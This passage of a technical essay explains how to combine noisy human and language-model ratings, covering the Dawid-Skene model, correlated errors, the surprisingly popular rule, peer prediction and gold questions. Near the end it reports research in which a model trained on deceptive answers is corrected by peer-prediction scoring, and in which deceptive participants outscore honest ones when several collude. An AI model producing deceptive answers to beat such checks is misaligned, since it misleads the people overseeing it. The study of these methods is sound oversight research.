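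The model assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true label. It also assumes that a rater's behavior stays the same throughout and depends on an item only through its true label (*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, 2021). The model therefore doesn't account for raters getting tired or for some questions being harder than others.

If $\ell_{ij}$ is the label that rater $j$ gives item $i$, the probability of the whole set of ratings, called the likelihood, is

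$$L=\prod_{i}\sum_{k}\pi_k\prod_{j}\theta^{(j)}_{k,\ell_{ij}}$$

For each possible true label, the inner product gives the probability that the raters who judged the item would have voted as they did. The sum runs over all possible labels because the true one is unknown, and the outer product combines the items. The aim is to find the matrices and the proportions $\pi$ that maximize $L$.

### How much each vote should count

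In the moons example, one rater with accuracy 0.9 who chose Saturn outweighed two raters with accuracy 0.6 who chose Jupiter, by odds of 4 to 1. In the likelihood, the Saturn term for that item is $0.5\times0.9\times0.4\times0.4=0.072$ and the Jupiter term is $0.5\times0.1\times0.6\times0.6=0.018$. Saturn's share of the total is $0.072/0.090$, or 0.80.

The same result comes from adding up weights. A rater of accuracy $p$ votes for Saturn with probability $p$ if Saturn is correct and $1-p$ if Jupiter is, so the vote multiplies the odds on Saturn by $p/(1-p)$. Independent votes multiply the odds one after another. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

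$$\ln\frac{P(\text{Saturn}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{Jupiter}\mid\text{votes})}=\ln\frac{\pi_S}{\pi_J}+\sum_j s_j\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

Here $s_j$ is +1 for a Saturn vote and −1 for a Jupiter vote. The best weight for a rater is therefore $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the log-odds of being right. Purificato and colleagues credit Nitzan and Paroush with showing that no other way of combining the votes makes fewer errors on average if the accuracies are known.

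| Accuracy | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

A rater who guesses at random has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their vote counts against the answer they chose. In the moons example, Saturn has a weight of 2.20 and Jupiter has 0.81. The difference of 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4, so the odds are again 4 to 1 for Saturn. Five weaker raters who agreed on Jupiter would have a combined weight of 2.03, still just short of the stronger rater's. Six would reach 2.43 and outvote the stronger rater, and the probability of Saturn would fall to 0.44.

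For these three raters, the most accurate verdict is the strongest rater's vote alone, which is right 90% of the time. A weighted vote always gives the same verdict, because the two weaker raters together can never outweigh the strongest. A majority vote would be right 79% of the time.

### The two steps of EM

Everything so far assumes that the raters' accuracies are known. With an answer key, we could find them by counting how often each rater's labels match it. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) describes the Dawid-Skene model as an approximation to the ideal case of known accuracies, using the same formula to combine votes but estimating the confusion matrices with the EM algorithm instead of counting against the true labels.

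EM starts from a guess, usually the proportion of votes for each label. It then alternates between two steps. The E-step (for expectation) takes the current matrices as correct and calculates the probability $q_{ik}$ that item $i$ has true label $k$:

$$q_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k\prod_j\theta^{(j)}_{k,\ell_{ij}}}{\sum_m\pi_m\prod_j\theta^{(j)}_{m,\ell_{ij}}}$$

This is the calculation that gave Saturn 0.80. The M-step (for maximization) takes those probabilities as correct and re-estimates everything else by counting. With $N$ items in total,

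$$\pi_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_{ik}\qquad\qquad\theta^{(j)}_{kl}=\frac{\sum_{i:\,\ell_{ij}=l}q_{ik}}{\sum_{i}q_{ik}}$$

where the sums for $\theta^{(j)}$ cover only the items that rater $j$ judged. Because the truth is uncertain, the counts are fractional. The moons question adds 0.80 of a correct answer to the stronger rater's tally and 0.20 of one to each of the others'.

Suppose each of the three raters has also judged 50 other questions, and we expect that the stronger rater got 45 right and each weaker rater got 30 right. After the moons question, the stronger rater's estimated accuracy is $45.8/51$, or 0.898, and each weaker rater's is $30.2/51$, or 0.592. Scoring the raters against the majority verdict would have given the stronger rater no credit for the question and the other two full credit.

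If the other tallies stay fixed, the next E-step raises the probability of Saturn from 0.80 to 0.81, because the gap between the raters has widened slightly. Raters gain weight by agreeing with likely answers, and their added weight makes the answers they support more likely. This feedback corrects many of the mistakes in a starting guess that is mostly right, but it can entrench the mistakes in one that is badly wrong.

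EM never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, so developers stop when the likelihood has nearly stopped rising or when the estimates barely change. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, give 0.001 as a typical threshold for changes in the estimates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) stopped when the log-likelihood changed by less than 0.000001 or after 100 rounds. Dawid and Skene called EM "slow but sure", but it is no longer slow, and Zheng and colleagues processed more than 98,000 answers in under 11 seconds.

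### What the ratings must contain

The Dawid-Skene model requires raters to label some of the same items. If every item has a single rating, raters can't be compared with one another, and the data show only how often each person chose each label. A lot of preference data is like this, since developers commonly pay for one judgment per pair. Applying the model to such data means collecting at least two more judgments on a good share of the pairs.

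The study of GitHub repositories had only two raters, both language models that classified code comments. One agreement rate can't determine two accuracies, so estimating them requires outside information. The researchers set the starting matrices from 400 human gold labels and added a prior assumption that both models were usually right.

The estimates also depend on which raters judge the same items. Suppose six raters split into two groups of three that never judge the same item. Each group's agreement rates can separate good raters from bad ones within the group, but the votes don't connect the two groups, and either could have its labels reversed.

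The second problem, label swapping, affects the whole model. Reversing every estimated true label and changing every accuracy $p$ to $1-p$ leaves the likelihood unchanged, just as the three-rater formula couldn't distinguish 0.9 from 0.1. To choose the sensible solution, we have to assume that raters are better than chance on the whole. In practice, starting from the majority vote is enough. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, say that this almost eliminates the risk of a swapped solution, and that a swap would be likely only when more than half of the labels are wrong.

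Raters who are wrong 90% of the time provide as much information as raters who are right 90% of the time, and a few gold labels would show whether to reverse their ratings. The claim that data from mostly wrong raters would be uninformative is therefore not quite right.

Raters' errors must also be independent given the true label. People who learned at school that Jupiter has the most moons will make the same error, and their agreement will raise the model's estimate of their accuracy. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model a simplified version of reality that has nonetheless proved very useful.

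### Too few items and bad starting points

A small example from Zheng and colleagues shows how much can hang on a handful of votes. Three workers judge whether pairs of product listings, for iPads and iPhones, describe the same product:

| Pair | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different | (no answer) | Same | Same |
| 2 | Same | Different | Different | Different |
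| 3 | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| 4 | Different | Same | Different | Different |
| 5 | Different | Same | Different | Different |
| 6 | Different | Different | Same | Same |

Majority vote ties on pair 1 and gets pair 6 wrong. Zheng and colleagues run a simpler method related to EM on these votes. It picks one answer per pair and weights each worker by $-\ln(\text{mistakes}/\text{most mistakes by anyone})$. It starts by labeling pair 1 "same", which gives workers 1, 2 and 3 a total of 3, 2 and 1 mistakes, respectively. Worker 3 therefore gets the most weight, and the method then gets all six pairs right.

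But this result depended on a lucky tie-break. If the method had started with "different", each worker would have had two mistakes, every weight would have been $-\ln(2/2)=0$, and no vote would have counted. The Dawid-Skene model handles a tie better, by recording it as 50-50.

Six items are also too few for the Dawid-Skene model. Its simplest version gives each worker one accuracy and treats both labels as equally common. Under the true answers, worker 3 is right on all six pairs, worker 1 on two of six and worker 2 on two of five. If worker 1 were instead always wrong, worker 2 would be right on four of five and worker 3 on four of six, and the votes would be 2.4 times as likely as under the true answers. Maximum likelihood would therefore rank this solution above the true answers, even though it gets pairs 4 and 5 wrong. Such solutions become less likely with more items or with a prior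 that raters are usually right.

Large projects have the same trouble with individual raters, because most crowdworkers judge a few items and a small number judge thousands. A newcomer who has given the likely answer five times out of five gets an estimated accuracy of 1 and an infinite weight, $\ln(1/0)$, which would outvote any number of veterans. The study of GitHub repositories used a prior that in effect adds 2 imaginary correct labels and 0.5 of each kind of wrong one to every row of the matrix. With two possible labels, the newcomer's estimated accuracy falls to $7/7.5$, or 0.93, and the weight to 2.64. That is still more weight than a veteran with a proven accuracy of 0.9 would get, so newcomers may need a stronger prior.

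EM can also stop at a local optimum, a set of estimates that no small change improves even though a better set exists. One test is to run it again from different starting estimates. When Zheng and colleagues started the Dawid-Skene model from workers' scores, mostly simulated, on 20 questions with known answers, its accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +1.2 percentage points across four datasets. A method that estimates a single accuracy per worker gained 7 points on one of them. The Dawid-Skene model seems fairly robust to its starting point on data of this size.

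### Difficulty, spamming and other additions

Researchers have extended the model in several directions. GLAD, by Whitehill and colleagues (2009), adds the difficulty of each item. The probability that rater $j$ is right about item $i$ is

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_j\beta_i}}$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the rater's ability and a larger $\beta_i$ means an easier item. A rater with an ability of 2.2 is right 90% of the time on an item with $\beta=1$, 99% of the time when $\beta=2$ and 61% of the time when $\beta=0.2$. Losing a vote on a hard item therefore costs a rater less than losing one on an easy item.

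As items get harder, GLAD moves every competent rater's accuracy towards 50%, but never below it. That suits a blurry photograph better than the moons question, where people with outdated knowledge do worse than chance. Item response theory, which is used to score exams, has an older formula that subtracts difficulty from ability and allows accuracy to fall below 50%. A rater with an ability of 1 facing a difficulty of 2 is right with probability $1/(1+e^{1})$, or 27%. Wullschleger and colleagues fitted formulas of this type without an answer key, and also combined them with Dawid-Skene confusion matrices.

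MACE (Hovy and colleagues, 2013) assumes that on each item a rater either gives the true label or spams, meaning they choose a label without regard to the item. It estimates how often each rater does each. Someone who answers 80% of two-choice questions properly and clicks at random on the rest will be right 90% of the time. If they always click the first answer when they aren't trying, they'll be right every time the first answer is correct and 80% of the time when the second is. MACE fits hurried raters well, but it doesn't account for attentive raters who sincerely hold a false belief, such as that Jupiter has more moons than Saturn.

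Raykar and colleagues (2010) trained a classifier and estimated rater accuracy jointly. The classifier replaces the fixed proportion $\pi$ with a prediction for each item based on its features, such as the words in an answer. If it gives Saturn a probability of only 0.3 before any votes come in, the odds of 4 to 1 from the three raters shrink to 1.7 to 1, and the probability of Saturn falls from 0.80 to 0.63. The classifier can help on items with few votes because it applies what it learned from similar items. But it is trained on the same raters' votes, so if they tend to choose long answers, it will predict that long answers are correct.

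Bayesian pooling helps estimate the accuracy of raters who have judged few items. *TrueLabel + Confusions* compares the Dawid-Skene model, which gives each rater a separate confusion matrix, with a model in which all raters share one, and proposes a compromise that draws individual matrices towards a common pattern. Suppose the pattern counts as much as 20 labels at 70% accuracy. A newcomer who is right five times out of five then gets an estimate of $(5+14)/25$, or 0.76, and a weight of 1.15. A veteran with 180 right out of 200 gets $(180+14)/220$, or 0.88, and a weight of 2.01, so the newcomer no longer outranks the veteran. Another variant sorts raters into communities and pools only within each one.

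### When majority vote is already the best rule

More elaborate methods can beat a majority vote only if the raters or the labels differ in some useful way. Purificato and colleagues worked out the conditions for two-choice questions. When all raters have the same error rate $\varrho$, which is below one half and equal for both labels, majority vote matches the best possible rule if and only if the share of items with each label lies between $\varrho$ and $1-\varrho$.

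For preference pairs in random order, the correct answer comes first about half the time, so the condition always holds, and a developer with equally accurate raters would gain nothing from estimating their accuracy. Marking factual errors is different because errors are the less common label. Suppose 24.6% of texts contain an error, as in the authoritative texts that Hosking and colleagues checked, and three raters are each right 70% of the time. If two mark an error and one doesn't, the odds of an error are $(0.246/0.754)\times(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.76 to 1, so the text probably has no error even though the majority marked one.

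Small differences in accuracy between raters don't change the weighted result. With three raters, weighting overturns a majority only if one rater's weight exceeds the combined weight of the other two. A rater with accuracy 0.8 has a weight of 1.39, which is too low to overrule two raters with accuracy 0.7, whose weights total 1.69, but a rater with accuracy 0.9 can overrule them.

### How the methods compare in practice

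Zheng and colleagues tested 17 methods on five crowdsourced datasets with known answers. These are the accuracies on the four that involved choosing a label:

| Task | Answers per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two products the same? | 3 | 89.7% | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| Is a tweet positive about a company? | 20 | 93.3% | 96.0% | 95.2% |
| How relevant is a document? (four choices) | 4.9 | 54.2% | 61.3% | 53.6% |
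| How adult is a website? (four choices) | 8.4 | 36.0% | 36.1% | 36.5% |

Accuracy understates the gain on the product task because only about 13% of the pairs were the same product, so a method could score well by calling every pair different. F1 combines the share of matching pairs a method finds with the share of its claimed matches that are right. On this measure, the Dawid-Skene model scored 71.6%, compared with 60.2% for GLAD and 59.1% for majority vote. Workers easily recognized different products, since one mismatched detail is enough to tell them apart, but they often missed matches. A confusion matrix can represent this difference in error rates, which a single ability score would hide.

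On the website task, the average worker matched the answer key on 65% of the sites they judged, yet no method scored above 37%. This could happen if a few people judged many sites poorly, or if many workers made the same mistakes. Accuracy stopped improving after about five answers per site, so more votes of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

No method was best on every dataset, and some did much worse than majority vote. One scored 64.6% on the product task, 25 points below majority vote. Zheng and colleagues recommend majority vote for anyone who wants a simple method and has more than 20 answers per item, and the Dawid-Skene model for anyone who wants good results with little extra work. GLAD scored lower than Dawid-Skene on the relevance task and took over an hour and a half, compared with 11 seconds. On the fifth dataset, where workers rated the strength of an emotion on a numerical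 scale, the plain average did better than every method that estimated reliability.

Wullschleger and colleagues ran a newer comparison on six datasets. The table gives F1 scores, ordered by how much the raters' accuracies varied (their standard deviation, in percentage points). The last column is one of their own models, which combines item difficulty with confusion matrices:

| Task | Spread of accuracy | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | GLAD | MACE | Difficulty plus matrices |
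|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genres | 24.4 | 69.4 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 79.8 | 78.6 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 17.2 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| Lookalike animals | 14.6 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 84.6 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 12.4 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 92.2 | 93.1 |
| Photographs, 3 labels each | 6.2 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 91.5 |
| Photographs, about 51 labels each | 5.7 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.3 |

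The gains over majority vote are almost always smaller where raters differ less in accuracy, as the theory predicts. Where raters were nearly equal, the Dawid-Skene model did no better than majority vote, and on one set of photographs it did slightly worse. Part of the spread in accuracy in the music data is due to chance, because raters there had judged only 67 clips on average. Over ten genres, that is fewer than seven labels per row of a confusion matrix, which probably explains why MACE, which has far less to estimate, did better. The models based on exam scoring were the most consistent overall and had the top score on four of the six datasets, though by small margins.

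Labelling the animal photographs is the closest of these tasks to lay fact-checking. Twenty laypeople tried to tell similar-looking species apart, and each labelled about 2,600 pictures, so there was plenty of data on every rater. The confusion matrices clearly helped, but the best method closed only about a fifth of the gap between majority vote and a perfect score.

Wullschleger and colleagues also checked the estimates of rater ability by comparing them with estimates from the same models fitted to the true answers. The two sets of ability scores correlated strongly on every dataset except the photographs with three labels each. Item difficulty was harder to recover. The ability results are encouraging for a developer who wants to know which raters to trust, though none of the six tasks involved judging an AI assistant's answers.

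The models' probabilities matter as well as the labels they choose, particularly if a developer plans to give doubtful labels less weight. The Brier score measures the quality of these probabilities as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. On the photographs with three labels each, GLAD scored 0.131, while the Dawid-Skene model scored 0.171, barely better than the 0.177 for treating every majority label as certain. Even when the Dawid-Skene model chooses labels well, the probabilities it gives them can be too high.

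Better labels don't always produce a better model. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) replaced training labels with simulated crowd votes. Dawid-Skene labels improved one of two classifiers by 1.2 to 1.8 F1 points over majority-vote labels and changed the other's score by less than a point. Wullschleger and colleagues used real votes. Their classifiers trained on Dawid-Skene labels gained about 4 points on music genres and 2 on lookalike animals, but lost about 1 on the photographs with three labels each.

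## What happens when most raters make the same mistake?

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that raters make errors independently. This is doubtful for lay raters judging an assistant's answers, because an assertive tone misleads many of them at once.

Suppose a developer has a large set of preference pairs, each with one correct answer. On 70% of the pairs, each lay rater picks the correct answer with probability 0.9. On the other 30%, which I'll call misleading pairs, the false answer is the more assertive one and each rater is right with probability 0.3. A single rater is right $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.3=72\%$ of the time. This is how a majority vote does:

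| Number of raters | Majority right, if all errors were independent | Majority actually right | Majority right on misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% | 30% |
| 3 | 81% | 75% | 22% |
| 9 | 92% | 73% | 10% |
| 25 | 99% | 71% | 2% |

Beyond three raters, extra votes make the majority slightly less accurate. A very large crowd would be right on every ordinary pair and wrong on every misleading one, for an overall accuracy of 70%.

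When most raters make the same mistake, adding more raters increases confidence in the false answer. With nine raters, a typical vote on a misleading pair is 6 to 3 for the false answer. Someone who knew that raters were right 72% of the time and assumed their errors were independent would calculate the odds that the false answer is correct as $(0.72/0.28)^3$, or 17 to 1. With 25 raters, a typical vote of 18 to 7 gives odds of over 30,000 to 1.

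### What the model recovers

The Dawid-Skene model infers the "true label" only from the raters' votes, by finding the hidden label that best explains them. If raters are right with probability 0.3 on a misleading pair, their votes have the same distribution as if the other answer were correct and they were right with probability 0.7. When the model assumes each rater has a single accuracy, the second explanation fits better because it makes the raters' accuracy look more consistent across the whole set.

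If we assume that raters are better than chance overall, the labels can't all be reversed, but 30% of them still could be.

The estimated accuracies are also wrong. Two lay raters agree on 82% of ordinary pairs and 58% of misleading ones, or 74.8% of all pairs. The three-rater formula estimates 85% accuracy from that agreement rate, but the true accuracy is 72%.

An expert who is right on every pair would match the verdict of the nine lay raters 73% of the time, because that is how often the verdict is correct. The average lay rater matches it 85% of the time. Weights based on these agreement rates would be 0.99 for the expert and 1.70 for each lay rater, and a developer who dropped the rater with the lowest rate would drop the expert.

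When most raters make the same mistake, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single rater. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 language models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though with 15 models some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

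### What gold labels change

If gold labels show that raters are right on only 30% of misleading pairs, their votes on those pairs get a weight of $\ln(0.3/0.7)$, or −0.85, so the developer takes the answer that most raters rejected. With nine raters, reversing the majority vote this way gives the correct label on 90% of misleading pairs instead of 10%, and overall accuracy rises from 73% to 97%. Fifty gold-labelled misleading pairs are usually enough to show that raters' accuracy on such pairs is below half.

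The 97% depends on recognising misleading pairs, which is difficult because a developer can see which answer is more assertive but not whether it is false. Suppose that in another 30% of all pairs the correct answer is the more assertive one, and raters are right on these with probability 0.9. Reversing the votes wherever one answer is more assertive would lower overall accuracy to 67%, which is worse than leaving the votes unchanged.

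A confusion matrix handles this better. Raters choose the assertive answer with probability 0.9 when it is correct and 0.7 when it is false, so a vote for it multiplies the odds that it is correct by only $0.9/0.7$, or about 1.3, while a vote against it divides them by 3. With nine raters, the best rule is to accept the assertive answer only if at least eight of them choose it, which gives an overall accuracy of 87%.

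The 0.3 probability also has to hold for each misleading pair. Suppose instead that it is an average, and raters are right with probability 0.05 on half of these pairs and 0.55 on the other half. Reversing every vote now gives 91% accuracy overall, but it cuts accuracy on the second half from 62% to 38%.

### Letting accuracy vary with the type of item

Without gold labels, a developer could still sort the pairs by type and estimate a separate accuracy for each type. This assumes that raters err independently within each type, which is weaker than assuming they err independently across all pairs. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) point out in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that models with item difficulty, such as GLAD, typically keep this weaker assumption.

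Estimating rater accuracy from votes alone isn't enough to detect a mistake that most raters share. Even if a developer could separate out all the misleading pairs, accuracies of 0.3 and 0.7 would fit the votes on those pairs equally well. Starting EM from the majority vote leads to 0.7, which is wrong here. To choose between the two values, the developer has to either assume that raters are better than chance on every type of pair, which is false in this case, or use information other than the votes. The method is better suited to pairs where raters are tired or nearly guessing but still right at least half the time.

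### Models of correlated raters

Another approach is to measure how strongly raters' errors go together and discount their agreement. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a formula for the effective number of judges. If $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between their errors, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

In the lay-rater example, the correlation is 0.375, so nine raters carry about as much information as 2.25 independent raters. Hiring more raters can't raise that figure above $1/0.375$, or about 2.7. As Hossain and colleagues stress, the figure describes the loss of information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Measuring the correlation requires some trusted labels, because without them nobody knows which votes are errors.

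Their own data come from language models acting as judges. Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 on 1,133 preference pairs, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors were more correlated, at 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

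Agreement can still be useful when raters make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that consensus among different models was the best way to choose between candidate answers on several reasoning benchmarks, though the models' shared errors limited its accuracy.

Some methods try to learn the dependence between raters from their votes. *Exploiting Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks with Latent Worker/Task Correlation Information* (2020) describes EBCC, which divides each true label into subtypes and models how raters' votes correlate within them. In the lay-rater example, with the answers in random order, the share of raters who choose the first answer would cluster around 90%, 70%, 30% and 10%. The first answer is correct in the 90% and 30% clusters, but the votes fit just as well if it is correct in the 90% and 70% clusters, which is the more natural reading.

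A developer who knew the right grouping could do better without looking at the answers. With nine raters, the best rule would be to accept the majority's choice when at least seven agree and the minority's choice when only five or six do. That rule is right 80% of the time, but a developer couldn't tell from the votes alone that it's the right one to use.

Balasubramanian and colleagues use Ising models, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. Let $J_j$ be 1 if judge $j$ votes for label 1 and 0 if not. The log-odds of label 1 are then

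$$b_0+\sum_j a_jJ_j+\sum_{j<k}b_{jk}J_jJ_k$$

Each $a_j$ is the weight of one judge's vote, and each $b_{jk}$ adjusts the total when judges $j$ and $k$ both vote for label 1. A negative $b_{jk}$ keeps a habit the two judges share from being fully counted twice. If judges vote together to the same degree under both labels, the $b_{jk}$ terms are zero, although the dependence still affects the estimates of the other terms.

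The researchers prove that weighting judges' votes as if their errors were independent can produce mistakes at a constant rate no matter how many judges are added, even when each judge is better than chance. In the same situation, a rule that accounts for the dependence between judges would make almost no mistakes. But the proof assumes the correct model is already known, and the researchers don't guarantee that fitting the model to votes will find it.

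They also tested the method with six language models as judges:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted, assuming independence | Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

These gains are substantial, but the "true" toxicity label was itself a majority vote of people, so a mistake most of them made would count as correct. The summary task is closer to fact-checking, because the wrong summaries contained planted factual inconsistencies. About half the summaries were correct, so guessing would score about 50%, and 68% is still poor.

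The method would be harder to use on a crowd of lay raters. It needs 43 parameters for six judges but would need 1,641 for forty raters, and every pair of raters would need to have rated many of the same items. On some data, rules more elaborate than majority voting may not be worth the trouble. Hossain and colleagues built a selector that used 100 trusted labels to choose between majority voting and three alternatives, and it chose majority voting on each of eight factuality datasets.

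### The surprisingly popular answer

Asking raters for more than a vote can supply some of the information that votes alone lack. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask people to choose an answer and predict how others will vote. Their rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

Votes and confidence aren't enough to identify the correct answer. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (no, it's Harrisburg) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (yes). On both questions, two-thirds vote yes and are 67% confident, and the rest vote no and are 83% confident. Because the figures are the same but the correct answers differ, no rule based on those figures can get both questions right.

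The predictions differ, however. People in the model know that about 95% would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 67% if it weren't. They aren't sure which is true, so their predictions fall between the two. The actual 67% is lower than predicted, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer. For Columbia, 67% would vote yes if it were the capital and 17% if it weren't, so the actual 67% is higher than predicted and "yes" is the surprisingly popular answer.

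Instead of independence, the rule assumes that people know how the votes would divide if each answer were true. For the moons question, suppose 70% of raters choose Jupiter. Jupiter voters expect 90% to agree with them, while Saturn voters, who remember what everyone learned at school, expect 75% to choose Jupiter. Jupiter's 70% is below the average prediction of 85.5%, so the rule correctly picks Saturn. If people underestimated how common the misconception was and predicted 60%, the rule would pick Jupiter.

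Prelec and colleagues tried the rule on 490 items and found 21.3% fewer errors than with majority voting. Errors fell by 48% in the study of state capitals but by only 14% in the study of general knowledge, the only one that used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Predictions in that study were between 40% and 60% for 81% of the items, so the rule could rarely overturn a majority. The general knowledge study is the closest to ordinary preference rating, so I expect gains nearer to 14% than 48%.

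In the study of art prices, professionals shared an error much like the one in the lay-rater example. The average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional's estimate took into account that expensive works are rare, so a majority vote counted the same background knowledge repeatedly. The surprisingly popular rule effectively lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

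The rule can't help if nobody knows the answer or if the available evidence is misleading. For it to work on preference pairs, the raters who aren't swayed by an assertive answer would also have to expect that others will be. Raters who find it too hard to predict others' choices and say 50% do limited damage, because their predictions only move the result back towards the majority.

Predictions are harder to collect when raters rank several answers. A full prediction would cover every possible order, and nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) therefore adapts the method to partial votes and predictions.

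The rule has helped language models little. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) sampled 25 answers from each of five models. On 100 factual true-or-false questions, the rule came within about two percentage points of majority voting for every model. A second test used 35 very hard questions, but its results are hard to interpret because the main text reports that the rule favored wrong answers, while the appendix reports large gains. The researchers argue that errors in human crowds are sufficiently independent because people draw on varied experiences. This overstates how independent human errors are, as the example of the art professionals shows.

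### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores people by how much their answers help to predict other people's. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a set of slides by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, introduces the idea as a way for a layperson to evaluate expertise. A circle of radius 1 that rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3 turns 4 times, though the obvious answer is 3. The problem appeared in the 1982 SAT, and the person who set it got it wrong. Someone who knows that the answer is 4 can guess that most people will say 3, but someone who says 3 is unlikely to guess that anyone will say 4.

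A layperson could therefore rank two people by seeing which of them predicts the other's answer. But a dishonest person could predict carefully and answer at random. The full method, which Qiu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, asks participants only for answers and has a separate language model make the predictions. The score of participant $s$ is

$$S_s=\sum_t\sum_j\left[\ln P_j(A_t\mid A_s)-\ln P_j(A_t)\right]$$

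where $P_j(A_t)$ is the probability that predictor $j$ gives to participant $t$'s answer, and $P_j(A_t\mid A_s)$ is the probability after seeing $s$'s answer. If the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, $s$ gains 0.47. If it falls to 0.3, $s$ loses 0.51.

The theory assumes a shared prior instead of independent errors, meaning that all participants and predictors start with the same beliefs about how answers go together. Under that assumption, nobody can expect to gain by lying while everyone else is honest. A second theorem relaxes the assumption for large, varied groups. However, "honest" here means reporting what you believe, so a rater who mistakenly believes that Jupiter has the most moons is being honest when they say so.

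The method can even favour a shared error when raters give only their votes. Suppose six of nine raters wrongly choose Jupiter and the other three choose Saturn. The predictor starts at 50% for each answer and raises whichever answer it has just seen to 60%. A Jupiter voter then scores $5\ln1.2+3\ln0.8=0.24$ from the other eight raters, and a Saturn voter scores $2\ln1.2+6\ln0.8=-0.97$. An explanation could help the Saturn voter. For example, a note that Jupiter held the record until 2019 would let the predictor anticipate the Jupiter votes. But a preference rating is usually one click, without the 300 to 1,000 words of reasoning that answers in the experiments typically contained.

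Peer prediction had some success in experiments with longer answers. Qiu and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then used DPO to train it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model it was correcting. It also worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge.

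The correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge, the subject closest to the moons question, it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. The comparison covered only three models, so each subject's figure is rough, but the general knowledge result suggests that the scores may be unreliable for checking everyday facts.

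The researchers also varied how many of the four participants were deceptive. With one predictor, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or more were. With a much smaller predictor, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The theorems don't cover participants who collude.

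A different problem arises when an expert knows a fact and is aware that nobody else knows it. According to the slides, the expert has no incentive to report the fact, because it won't help predict anyone's answer. The proposed remedy, described there as more of a heuristic than a robust solution, is to use a group large and varied enough that nobody can be sure of being the only one who knows.

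## What do questions with known answers reveal about a rater?

A gold question compares a rater's answer with a known one instead of with other raters' answers, so a mistake that most raters share still counts as a mistake. Developers use gold questions alongside other checks that are easy to confuse with them:

| Check | What the rater sees | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
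| Attention check | An instruction such as "please select the first option" | The rater read the item | Any lack of knowledge |
| Entry test | Questions with known answers, before the paid work starts | The rater could do the work that day | Later tiredness or haste |
| Hidden gold question | An item with a gold label that looks like the others | The rater got that kind of item right during ordinary work | Skills that the gold questions don't cover |
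| Repeated item | A pair the rater has already judged | The rater gives the same answer twice | A belief that is stable but false |

A rater who believes that Jupiter has the most moons could pass an attention check in the moons pair, choose Jupiter both times if the pair is repeated, and do well on an entry test about other subjects. Only a gold question about moons, or about something else that has changed since they left school, is likely to reveal that their knowledge is out of date. In experiments by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers nearly always noticed when a text answered the wrong prompt but missed most factual errors.

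A gold question about a fact also has to ask about the fact, not which answer the rater prefers. Coyne gives an example of suitable wording: "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?"

### A score from 20 questions

Suppose a rater gets 16 of 20 gold questions right, a score of 80%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to find the range of true accuracies that fit such a score. For a score of $\hat p$ on $n$ questions, it is

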